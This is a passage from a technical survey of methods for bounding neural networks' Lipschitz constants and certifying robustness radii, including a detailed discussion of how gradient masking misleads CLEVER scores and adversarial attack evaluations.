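on the interval from −1 to 1, with x₀ = 0. Its slope is −9(a₁ + a₂), where a₁ and a₂ show whether each unit is on. The first unit is on only to the right of 0.2 and the second only to the left of −0.2, so they are never on together and the true constant is 9. Fast-Lip considers each unit separately, finds that both can switch, and returns 18.

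LipLP is LipMIP without the requirement that each a be a whole number. In the example, the inequalities that tie a to z then become a₁ ≤ (1 + x)/1.2 and a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/1.2, so a₁ + a₂ can reach 5/3 and the bound is 15. LipLP partly accounts for the conflict between the two units because both inequalities involve the same x.

| Method | Slope | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9 | 0.111 |
| LipLP | 15 | 0.067 |
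| Fast-Lip | 18 | 0.056 |

All three radii are safe because they are smaller than 0.311, the distance at which the decision flips. If the ball's radius were reduced to 0.2, both units would be off throughout the ball, and all three methods would give a slope of zero.

*Towards Fast Computation* presents Fast-Lip and a related method, Fast-Lin, which does not use a Lipschitz constant. For each ReLU that can switch on or off within the ball, Fast-Lin uses two parallel lines to enclose the ReLU's graph. This gives linear upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over the ball. On small networks, the certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum distortion, and the methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact search. They also handled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to seven layers and over 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core.

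Fast-Lip is fast, but its bounds become looser, and so less useful, as networks grow. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) compared it with their own method, ZLip, on networks that generate images. Fast-Lip bounds each unit separately, so it does not capture how the units depend on one another. ZLip uses zonotopes, which are projections of higher-dimensional boxes and can represent linear relationships between units. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another, so only the nonlinear steps introduce errors.

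On the largest fully connected MNIST model of one type, the average bound was 57 million with Fast-Lip and 6,560 with ZLip. Both are valid upper bounds, so nearly all of Fast-Lip's value was overestimation. ZLip took 1.4 seconds and Fast-Lip took 0.004 seconds. Using ZLip's bounds also made LipMIP up to 100 times faster on small networks with two inputs, and LipMIP's results remained exact.

### Certified bounds for deeper networks

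LipSDP, one of the upper bounds in the comparison, comes from a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix covers the whole network, so the computation needed rises steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local replaces this single program with a sequence of small problems, one for each layer, and its computation grows only in proportion to depth.

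The method also uses the size of the input region. Suppose the bound for the first few layers implies that a unit's input changes by at most K times the Euclidean change in the network's input. Within a ball of radius R, the unit's input then stays within KR of its value at the centre. If this range excludes zero, a ReLU's slope is fixed, and for a smooth activation the range limits how much the slope can vary. These narrower limits on the slope improve the bound for the next layer.

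Xu and Sivaranjani offer three versions, which differ in how much freedom each small problem has. Their largest test used a network with random weights, 70 layers of 120 units, five inputs and a smooth activation called ELU. For a ball of radius 1, a laptop gave these results:

| Version | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | Not reported |
| Closed form | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 3.4 seconds |
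| Fast | 52,767 | 5.9 minutes |
| Accurate | 4,764 | 24 minutes |

The accurate version improved on the product of layer norms by a factor of more than 10¹¹. No exact method can handle a network of this size, so the estimate's distance from the true constant is unknown.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested trained MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 units. They calculated certified radii at 20 test images for a network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The local bounds from the fast version gave an average radius 6.1 times as large as the product of layer norms did. The penalized network had lower local bounds than an ordinary one at every radius they tried, and PGD changed fewer of its decisions.

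### Exact constants by splitting the input space

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computes exact constants for any network built from linear pieces, in any p-norm. This includes networks with MaxMin, an activation that sorts the units' values in pairs. The algorithm is a branch-and-bound search:

1. Start with the whole input region and an upper bound on the slope in it, calculated from limits on each unit's behaviour, much as in Fast-Lip.
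2. Take the region with the highest upper bound and split it according to the state of one unit.
3. Calculate an upper bound for each part. If no unit can switch within a part, the network is linear there and its slope is exact.
4. Discard every part whose upper bound is below the largest exact slope found so far.
5. Repeat until no part remains that could contain a steeper slope.

An interrupted search still gives valid upper and lower bounds. Splittgerber applied it to small networks that predict numbers from tables of data, such as the quality of a wine from its chemical measurements. The constants are global and use the Euclidean norm:

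| Data | Hidden layers | Activation | Exact constant | LipSDP | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 16, 16 | ReLU | 11.21 | 11.22 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone | 16, 16 | MaxMin | 4.49 | 8.83 | 6 minutes |
| Wine | 12, 12 | ReLU | 1.74 | 1.84 | 37 seconds |
| Wine | 12, 12 | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.87 | 2.4 seconds |
| Wine | 24, 24 | MaxMin | 4.23 | 4.70 | 6 minutes |
| Bike sharing | 20, 16, 8 | ReLU | 10,802 | 5,895 | 10.9 hours |

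Two other runs did not finish. The wine network with two layers of 24 ReLUs was still running after 12 hours, and the bike-sharing network with MaxMin was still running after 24 hours. The MaxMin version of the same wine network took only six minutes, so network size alone does not determine the running time.

LipSDP should give an upper bound, but its figure for the bike-sharing network is 45% below the exact constant. In a classifier, this error would make a "certified" radius 83% too large. The same variant of LipSDP also returned 1.30 for the smaller wine network with ReLUs, where the exact constant is 1.74 (the table shows the result of another variant). The fault could lie in this variant or in the solver. In either case, a bound is certified only if the theorem behind it is correct and the software has satisfied the theorem's conditions.

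Smaller regions are much faster to search. For the larger MaxMin wine network, restricting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time from six minutes to five seconds and lowered the constant from 4.23 to 3.32. Since the robustness theorem requires only the constant near one input, exact methods may work on somewhat larger networks than the global results suggest.

### How closely the bounds enclose the true slope

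Let S be the largest slope that a search has found and U a certified upper bound for the same region and norm. The true constant L lies between S and U, so for a margin m, the radius m/L lies between m/U and m/S. Only m/U, capped at the region's radius R, is certified. The ratio U/S measures the remaining uncertainty without computing L exactly.

For small networks, the exact constants show where L falls within this range. In the table, S comes from random or grid points, and U is the lowest valid upper bound reported by the same study.

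| Network | Hidden units | S ÷ exact | U ÷ exact | U ÷ S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, ReLU | 24 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| Synthetic, ReLU | 70 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 2.1 |
| MNIST 1 or 7, ReLU | 60 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 2.4 |
| Wine, MaxMin | 48 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 2.9 |

In the last row, the true constant is close to the upper bound and well above S, even though S came from five million grid points. A wine network has 11 inputs, so that many points allow only about four values per input. The exact constant covers all possible inputs, so some of the gap may come from steeper places outside the grid. But even in the small box around the origin, the constant is 3.32, about twice the 1.63 found on the grid. In Nazarov and colleagues' comparison, samples also fell well short of the exact constant on a network with two layers of 20 units.

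For deep networks, the ratio depends mainly on the radius. Xu and Sivaranjani calculated bounds for random-weight networks with five inputs, layers of 128 units and leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. They compared these bounds with the gradient norm at the centre of the ball, which is a lower bound on L. The table gives the ratio of the two for the accurate version of their method.

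| Layers | Radius 1 | Radius 1/5 | Radius 1/25 | Radius 1/125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 6 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁷ | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 | 1.8 |

At a radius of 1/125, the gradient at the centre nearly equals the certified bound, so the slope is hardly steeper anywhere else in the ball. At a radius of 1, the same gradient could be very close to the maximum slope or many orders of magnitude below it. With only five inputs, sampling more points would take little compute and might raise the lower bound considerably.

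Even when the range is narrow, a small R gives a small certified radius, because the certified radius cannot exceed R. Suppose the 30-layer network has a margin of 0.001 at the centre. With R = 1/25, the upper bound of 0.009 is low enough to certify the whole ball, so the certified radius is 0.04. With R = 1/5, the upper bound rises to about 85,000, and the certified radius falls to about 10⁻⁸. The decision may well be stable far beyond 0.04, but this method cannot prove it.

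Exact constants have been computed only for networks far smaller than the seven-layer convolutional networks and the ImageNet classifiers that Weng and colleagues scored with CLEVER. Apart from toy problems with two inputs, the largest trained network with an exact constant in these studies has 70 hidden units. LipMIP has also solved some larger networks with random weights, but the error of an estimate can grow during training, so those results are weak evidence about trained networks. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to handle only the smallest convolutional networks unless it can exploit their structure, and Jordan and Dimakis consider exact values out of reach for networks with millions of parameters. For ResNet-50, even Khromov and Singh's upper and lower bounds are too far apart to help much.

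## How gradient masking misleads the estimates

In the cliff example, every computed gradient was informative, but random sampling missed a steep region. With gradient masking, the computed gradients themselves are uninformative. Masking was already known to make attacks fail when Goodfellow argued in 2018 that it also makes CLEVER overstate the safe radius.

### A staircase that rounds the input

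Goodfellow starts with an ordinary network that is easy to fool, and adds a step that rounds each input coordinate up to the next multiple of 1/c:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

If g is the original network's margin function, the new margin is g(h(x)). With c = 255, the rounding step leaves 8-bit images unchanged because their pixel values are multiples of 1/255. The new classifier makes the same decision as the old one on every 8-bit image, so every 8-bit adversarial example still works at the same distance.

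The function h is flat everywhere except at its jumps. A random point lands on a jump with probability zero, so by the chain rule every sampled gradient of g(h(x)) is zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant L is then zero, and the formula min(g(x₀)/L, R) gives the cap R. With the radius that Weng and colleagues used, every image would get a score of 5, however easy it is to fool.

CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz continuous functions. A staircase function is not Lipschitz continuous, because its output jumps by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow linear ramp. The ramps give the function a finite Lipschitz constant, so the robustness theorem applies, but a random point still rarely lands on a ramp if the ramps are narrow enough.

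### Ramps in many dimensions

Goodfellow's illustration has ramps that fill one fifth of each step. He gives the probability of a zero derivative as one minus the fraction of the step that the ramp fills, which is correct for a single coordinate. An image has thousands of coordinates, and its gradient is zero only if all of them lie outside their ramps.

Let r be the share of each step that the ramp fills. The ramp covers the whole rise of a step in a fraction r of its width, so its slope is 1/r. The ball that CLEVER samples is wide compared with the steps (for a CIFAR-10 image and R = 5, a coordinate typically varies by about 23 of them), so each coordinate lands on a ramp with probability close to r. If rounding barely changes the gradient of g, the i-th entry of the new gradient is ∂ᵢg/r with probability r and zero otherwise. Its average square is

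r · (∂ᵢg/r)² = (∂ᵢg)²/r.

Summing over the coordinates shows that the root-mean-square gradient norm rises by a factor of √(1/r), or about 2.2 for r = 0.2. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration would therefore cut the ℓ₂ score by more than half and make the network look less robust, the opposite of the effect he described. For ℓ∞ changes, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and its average stays the same.

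With d coordinates and N sampled points, every gradient is zero with probability

(1 − r)^(dN) ≈ e^(−rdN).

Sampling detects nothing only when rdN is well below 1. For a CIFAR-10 image and 512,000 points, r must be well below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows how narrower ramps affect a linear margin whose gradient has 3,072 entries of equal size. The norms are relative to the same network without the staircase.

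| Ramp share r | Chance that all 512,000 gradients are zero | Typical largest sampled norm otherwise | True largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Practically 0 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 10⁻³ | Practically 0 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Practically 0 | 26,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 21% | 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.8% | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |

As the ramps narrow, the score first becomes far too low, because a few samples land on extremely steep ramps. It jumps to the cap only once the ramps are so narrow that all the samples miss them.

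32-bit arithmetic is too coarse to resolve ramps this narrow. A share of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a width of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², while neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 1/255 and 1 are at least 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. For nearly all pixel values, the program would miss the ramp and compute the same result as the exact staircase. The ramps still matter for the theory because they show that Lipschitz continuity alone does not make the estimate reliable. In practice, the danger is exact rounding, which makes the sampling fail completely.

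### Rounding inside the computer

Goodfellow also argued more broadly that CLEVER's conditions never strictly hold on a computer, because computers round every number to a finite number of bits and so functions can change only in jumps. In *CLEVER*, the method's public code repository, huanzhang12 calls this argument incorrect because software can obtain gradients by automatic differentiation.

That answer is right for ordinary rounding errors. Rounding turns the output of a program that computes 3x into a very fine staircase, but automatic differentiation applies the rule for 3x and returns 3. The rounding would cause trouble only if someone estimated the slope from outputs at two extremely close inputs. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) provide some theoretical support in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. They prove that,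 for networks with bias parameters, automatic differentiation is correct at every machine-representable parameter setting where the derivative exists. However, their result covers derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, while CLEVER differentiates with respect to the input.

An explicit rounding step in the model has a derivative of zero between jumps. The software computes this derivative correctly, but the result is no use for finding adversarial examples.

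Saturation can also cause automatic differentiation to fail, an example Goodfellow gave. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) levels off at 1, and its derivative is σ(1 − σ). In 32-bit arithmetic, σ rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 17, so the computed derivative is zero. The true derivative there is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which can still matter if other layers multiply it by large weights.

### The reply

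Weng and colleagues answered Goodfellow in October 2018, in the paper that introduced the second-order score. They made three points:

- CLEVER differentiates the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it.
- CLEVER samples many random points, so it is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients around the data point.
- If the model contains a non-differentiable step such as rounding, the evaluator can substitute a more useful derivative for that step.

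The substitution is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced it to attack defended networks. The forward pass keeps the rounding step, but backpropagation treats that step as the identity function, whose derivative is 1. For each sampled point x, CLEVER then records the norm of ∇g at h(x).

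The choice of logits can matter a lot. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to distinguish filled-in from empty bubbles on ballots. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probabilities were exactly 1 and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The difference between these probabilities and the correct label is a factor in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so the gradient was exactly zero. In one ResNet-20, the loss gradient was zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 test images.

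When APGD followed the loss gradient, that network kept 100% accuracy with changes of up to 255/255, which allow an attacker to replace the image with any other. When APGD followed the gradient of the difference between the logits, accuracy fell to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. A sensitivity measure based on the loss would have made this network look perfectly flat, but one based on the logit margin would not have.

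However, using logits bypasses only the final softmax, and Goodfellow wrote about sigmoid units in the network generally. Hidden units can saturate too, as may have happened in the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs. Nearly all the samples fall far from the image, so sampling more points would not help if the flat regions are there too.

### Scores for a network that rounds its input

To test BPDA, Weng and colleagues used DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two input transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero. The other applied JPEG compression at quality 75. They used 100 validation images, skipping those the network misclassified, and 200 batches of 1,024 points. The table gives the average ℓ₂ scores and the average distance the CW attack needed on the same images.

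| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | CW distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rival | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

Without BPDA, the gradient through the rounding step would be zero and the scores would equal the cap. With BPDA, the scores fell by 22% to 28% for 3-bit colour and by 19% to 22% for JPEG. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not increase the network's intrinsic robustness. In support of this conclusion, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack an Inception-v3 network protected by the same two kinds of transformation and reduced its accuracy to zero.

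The reply therefore works for its intended purpose, since an evaluator who knows that a rounding step is masking the gradients can find out whether the network behind it is still sensitive. But the resulting number is no longer an estimate of the deployed function's Lipschitz constant. For an exact staircase, that constant is infinite unless the margin is the same on every step.

The BPDA score may not be a safe radius for the deployed function either. Suppose the input x is a single number, the original margin is g(z) = 0.495 − z, and a 3-bit rounding step h rounds x down to the nearest multiple of 1/8. At x₀ = 0.49, h(x₀) is 0.375 and the deployed margin g(h(x₀)) is 0.12. BPDA gives a slope of 1 everywhere, so the score is 0.12. But at x = 0.5, h(x) jumps to 0.5 and the margin becomes −0.005. The decision flips at a distance of 0.01, one twelfth of the score, because rounding turns a change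 of 0.01 in the input into a change of 0.125.

Real images have many pixels close to such a jump. If the pixel levels are evenly spread, about one pixel in 18 is a single level away from changing its 3-bit value. BPDA assumes that h(x) is close to x, but reducing a typical ImageNet image to 3-bit colour would move it by a Euclidean distance of about 27, more than a hundred times the CW distance for the strongest rival. Comparing the scores with attack distances on the transformed DenseNet would show whether the scores are too large, but Weng and colleagues report only one set of attack distances.

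### Was the objection about black-box access?

Weng and colleagues describe Goodfellow's objection as a concern about the black-box setting, where an evaluator sees only a model's outputs and must estimate gradients from small differences between them. They point out that CLEVER is a white-box tool, whose user knows how the network processes its input and can compute gradients by backpropagation.

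This description doesn't fit Goodfellow's note well. The note mentions neither black-box access nor finite differences. The staircase has a derivative of zero even with white-box access, and in the saturated sigmoid example, software has already computed the gradient and rounded it to zero. Only his claim that every function on a computer changes in jumps resembles the problem Weng and colleagues describe.

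Goodfellow had also accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who knows what is removing the gradient and can counteract it, for example by taking out the staircase. BPDA is a convenient way to do this. His remaining objection was that a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients are useless. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but they provide no test for whether it has failed.

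Some networks may have no obvious step to replace. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models without any component like JPEG compression. White-box access gives the evaluator all the weights of such a model but does not by itself show which part to change.

### Obfuscated gradients in published defences

Masking was common among the defences of the time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The other two were adversarial training and a variant of it. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven masked defences completely and the seventh partially.

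One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Without adversarial training, a classifier using it kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, but BPDA reduced that accuracy to zero.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient, which affect sampled gradient norms differently:

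| Kind | Cause | Remedy for attacks | Likely error in sampled norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Non-differentiable steps or numerical errors | BPDA | Too small, often zero |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or network at each use | Average the gradient over many random draws | Too large |
| Vanishing or exploding | Very long chains of computation | A change of variables | Too small or too large |

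When a classifier's gradients are stochastic and the quantity of interest is its average output, gradient norms from single random draws tend to overstate the slope of that average. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the average of several gradients cannot be longer than the average of their lengths. A randomized defence could therefore stop an attack and still lower the CLEVER score, so masking doesn't always make a sensitivity estimate too optimistic.

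### Warning signs from attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks fail on some images even when they may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

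They caution that these signs may not identify every case. The ballot classifiers showed the third and fifth signs. With the usual loss, APGD reduced one VGG-16 network's accuracy to zero at a limit of 64/255 but only to 45% at 255/255, even though the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

Researchers still use these signs to evaluate new defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that attacks on its defence grow stronger with more iterations and larger changes, and that the gradient-free Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests a defence that reduces the precision of its inputs, so its output changes in steps. Gradient-free and black-box attacks succeeded 19% to 32% of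 the time, which the paper describes as comparable to or lower than the rate for gradient-based attacks. This is weak evidence against masking, because a better gradient-free search might succeed more often.

Passing a standard set of attacks is not enough. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that adds random noise at several image resolutions and combines predictions from several layers with a sorting rule. They measured its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, adding one improvement to the attack at a time:

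| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adversarial examples made with a simple average instead of the sorting rule | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest single reductions came from replacing the sorting rule and from the final tuning. The defence had looked credible partly because its gradients resembled recognizable objects, as those of robust networks often do. Evidently, gradients that look meaningful to a person can still mislead an attack.

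The best substitute for a masking component is not always obvious. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One lost its robustness under adaptive attacks, a classic case of masking. Another held up much better, but at changes of 16/255 a trained substitute for the compressor sometimes gave a stronger attack than the compressor's true gradient. A CLEVER score computed with BPDA would also depend on the choice of substitute.

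### Checking a sensitivity estimate for masking

The warning signs of gradient masking apply to attacks, so they test a sensitivity estimate only indirectly. A gradient-free attack or an adversarial example transferred from a similar, undefended network can still show that an estimated safe radius is too large.

Stable gradient norms are weaker evidence against masking. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2025) studied spiking networks, in which each unit outputs only 0 or 1. The true derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so training substitutes the derivative of a smooth curve. Luu and Luu found stable gradient norms and took them as a sign that masking was not responsible for the networks' apparent robustness. But these norms are computed with the substitute derivative, so they would be stable even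 if that derivative were a poor guide to the network's decisions. Luu and Luu also acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their benchmark results.

CLEVER's own samples allow a simple check at almost no extra cost. Backpropagation requires the network's output at each sampled point x, so the margin there is already available. Any valid Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

|g(x) − g(x₀)| / ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ L

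for the deployed margin g. On the staircase, the margins differ between sampled points while the estimate of L is zero, so the contradiction is immediate. CLEVER could therefore give a warning in Goodfellow's main example. The check is much less sensitive to smaller errors, because random directions reveal only a small part of the gradient. For a linear margin with 3,072 coordinates, even 512,000 samples would expose only estimates that are too low by a factor of about ten or more.

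Comparing the computed gradient's slope along a direction v with the output's actual rate of change over a short step along v avoids this limitation. *DRIFT* (2025) makes this comparison on a defended ImageNet network, using ten random directions per image and steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median gradient norm of the loss was 1.67, and the two slopes typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01. *DRIFT* concludes that the gradients are informative.

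That conclusion depends on the scale of the slopes. In 150,528 dimensions, a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of about 0.004 along a random direction. If the reported differences are absolute, they are about as large as the slopes, and a gradient of zero might have passed the same test. Dividing the difference by the size of the slope would make the test more informative. Testing along the computed gradient instead of a random direction would also help, unless that gradient is zero.

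The comparison can also mislead when the change in input is too small. On a staircase with 255 steps, changing one coordinate by 0.0001 usually leaves it on the same flat piece, so the output stays the same and the comparison appears to confirm the zero gradient. Some changes should be large enough to cross several jumps, ideally as large as the safe radius in question.

An evaluator can also plant a known weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a test in which the evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. If the attack fails to find one, it is too weak. The attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of inputs. The same method could also test CLEVER, since a score larger than the distance to the planted example would be wrong. Because retraining the last layer leaves the earlier layers and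 any masking in them unchanged, the test could reveal a failure even if the evaluator does not know which component causes it.
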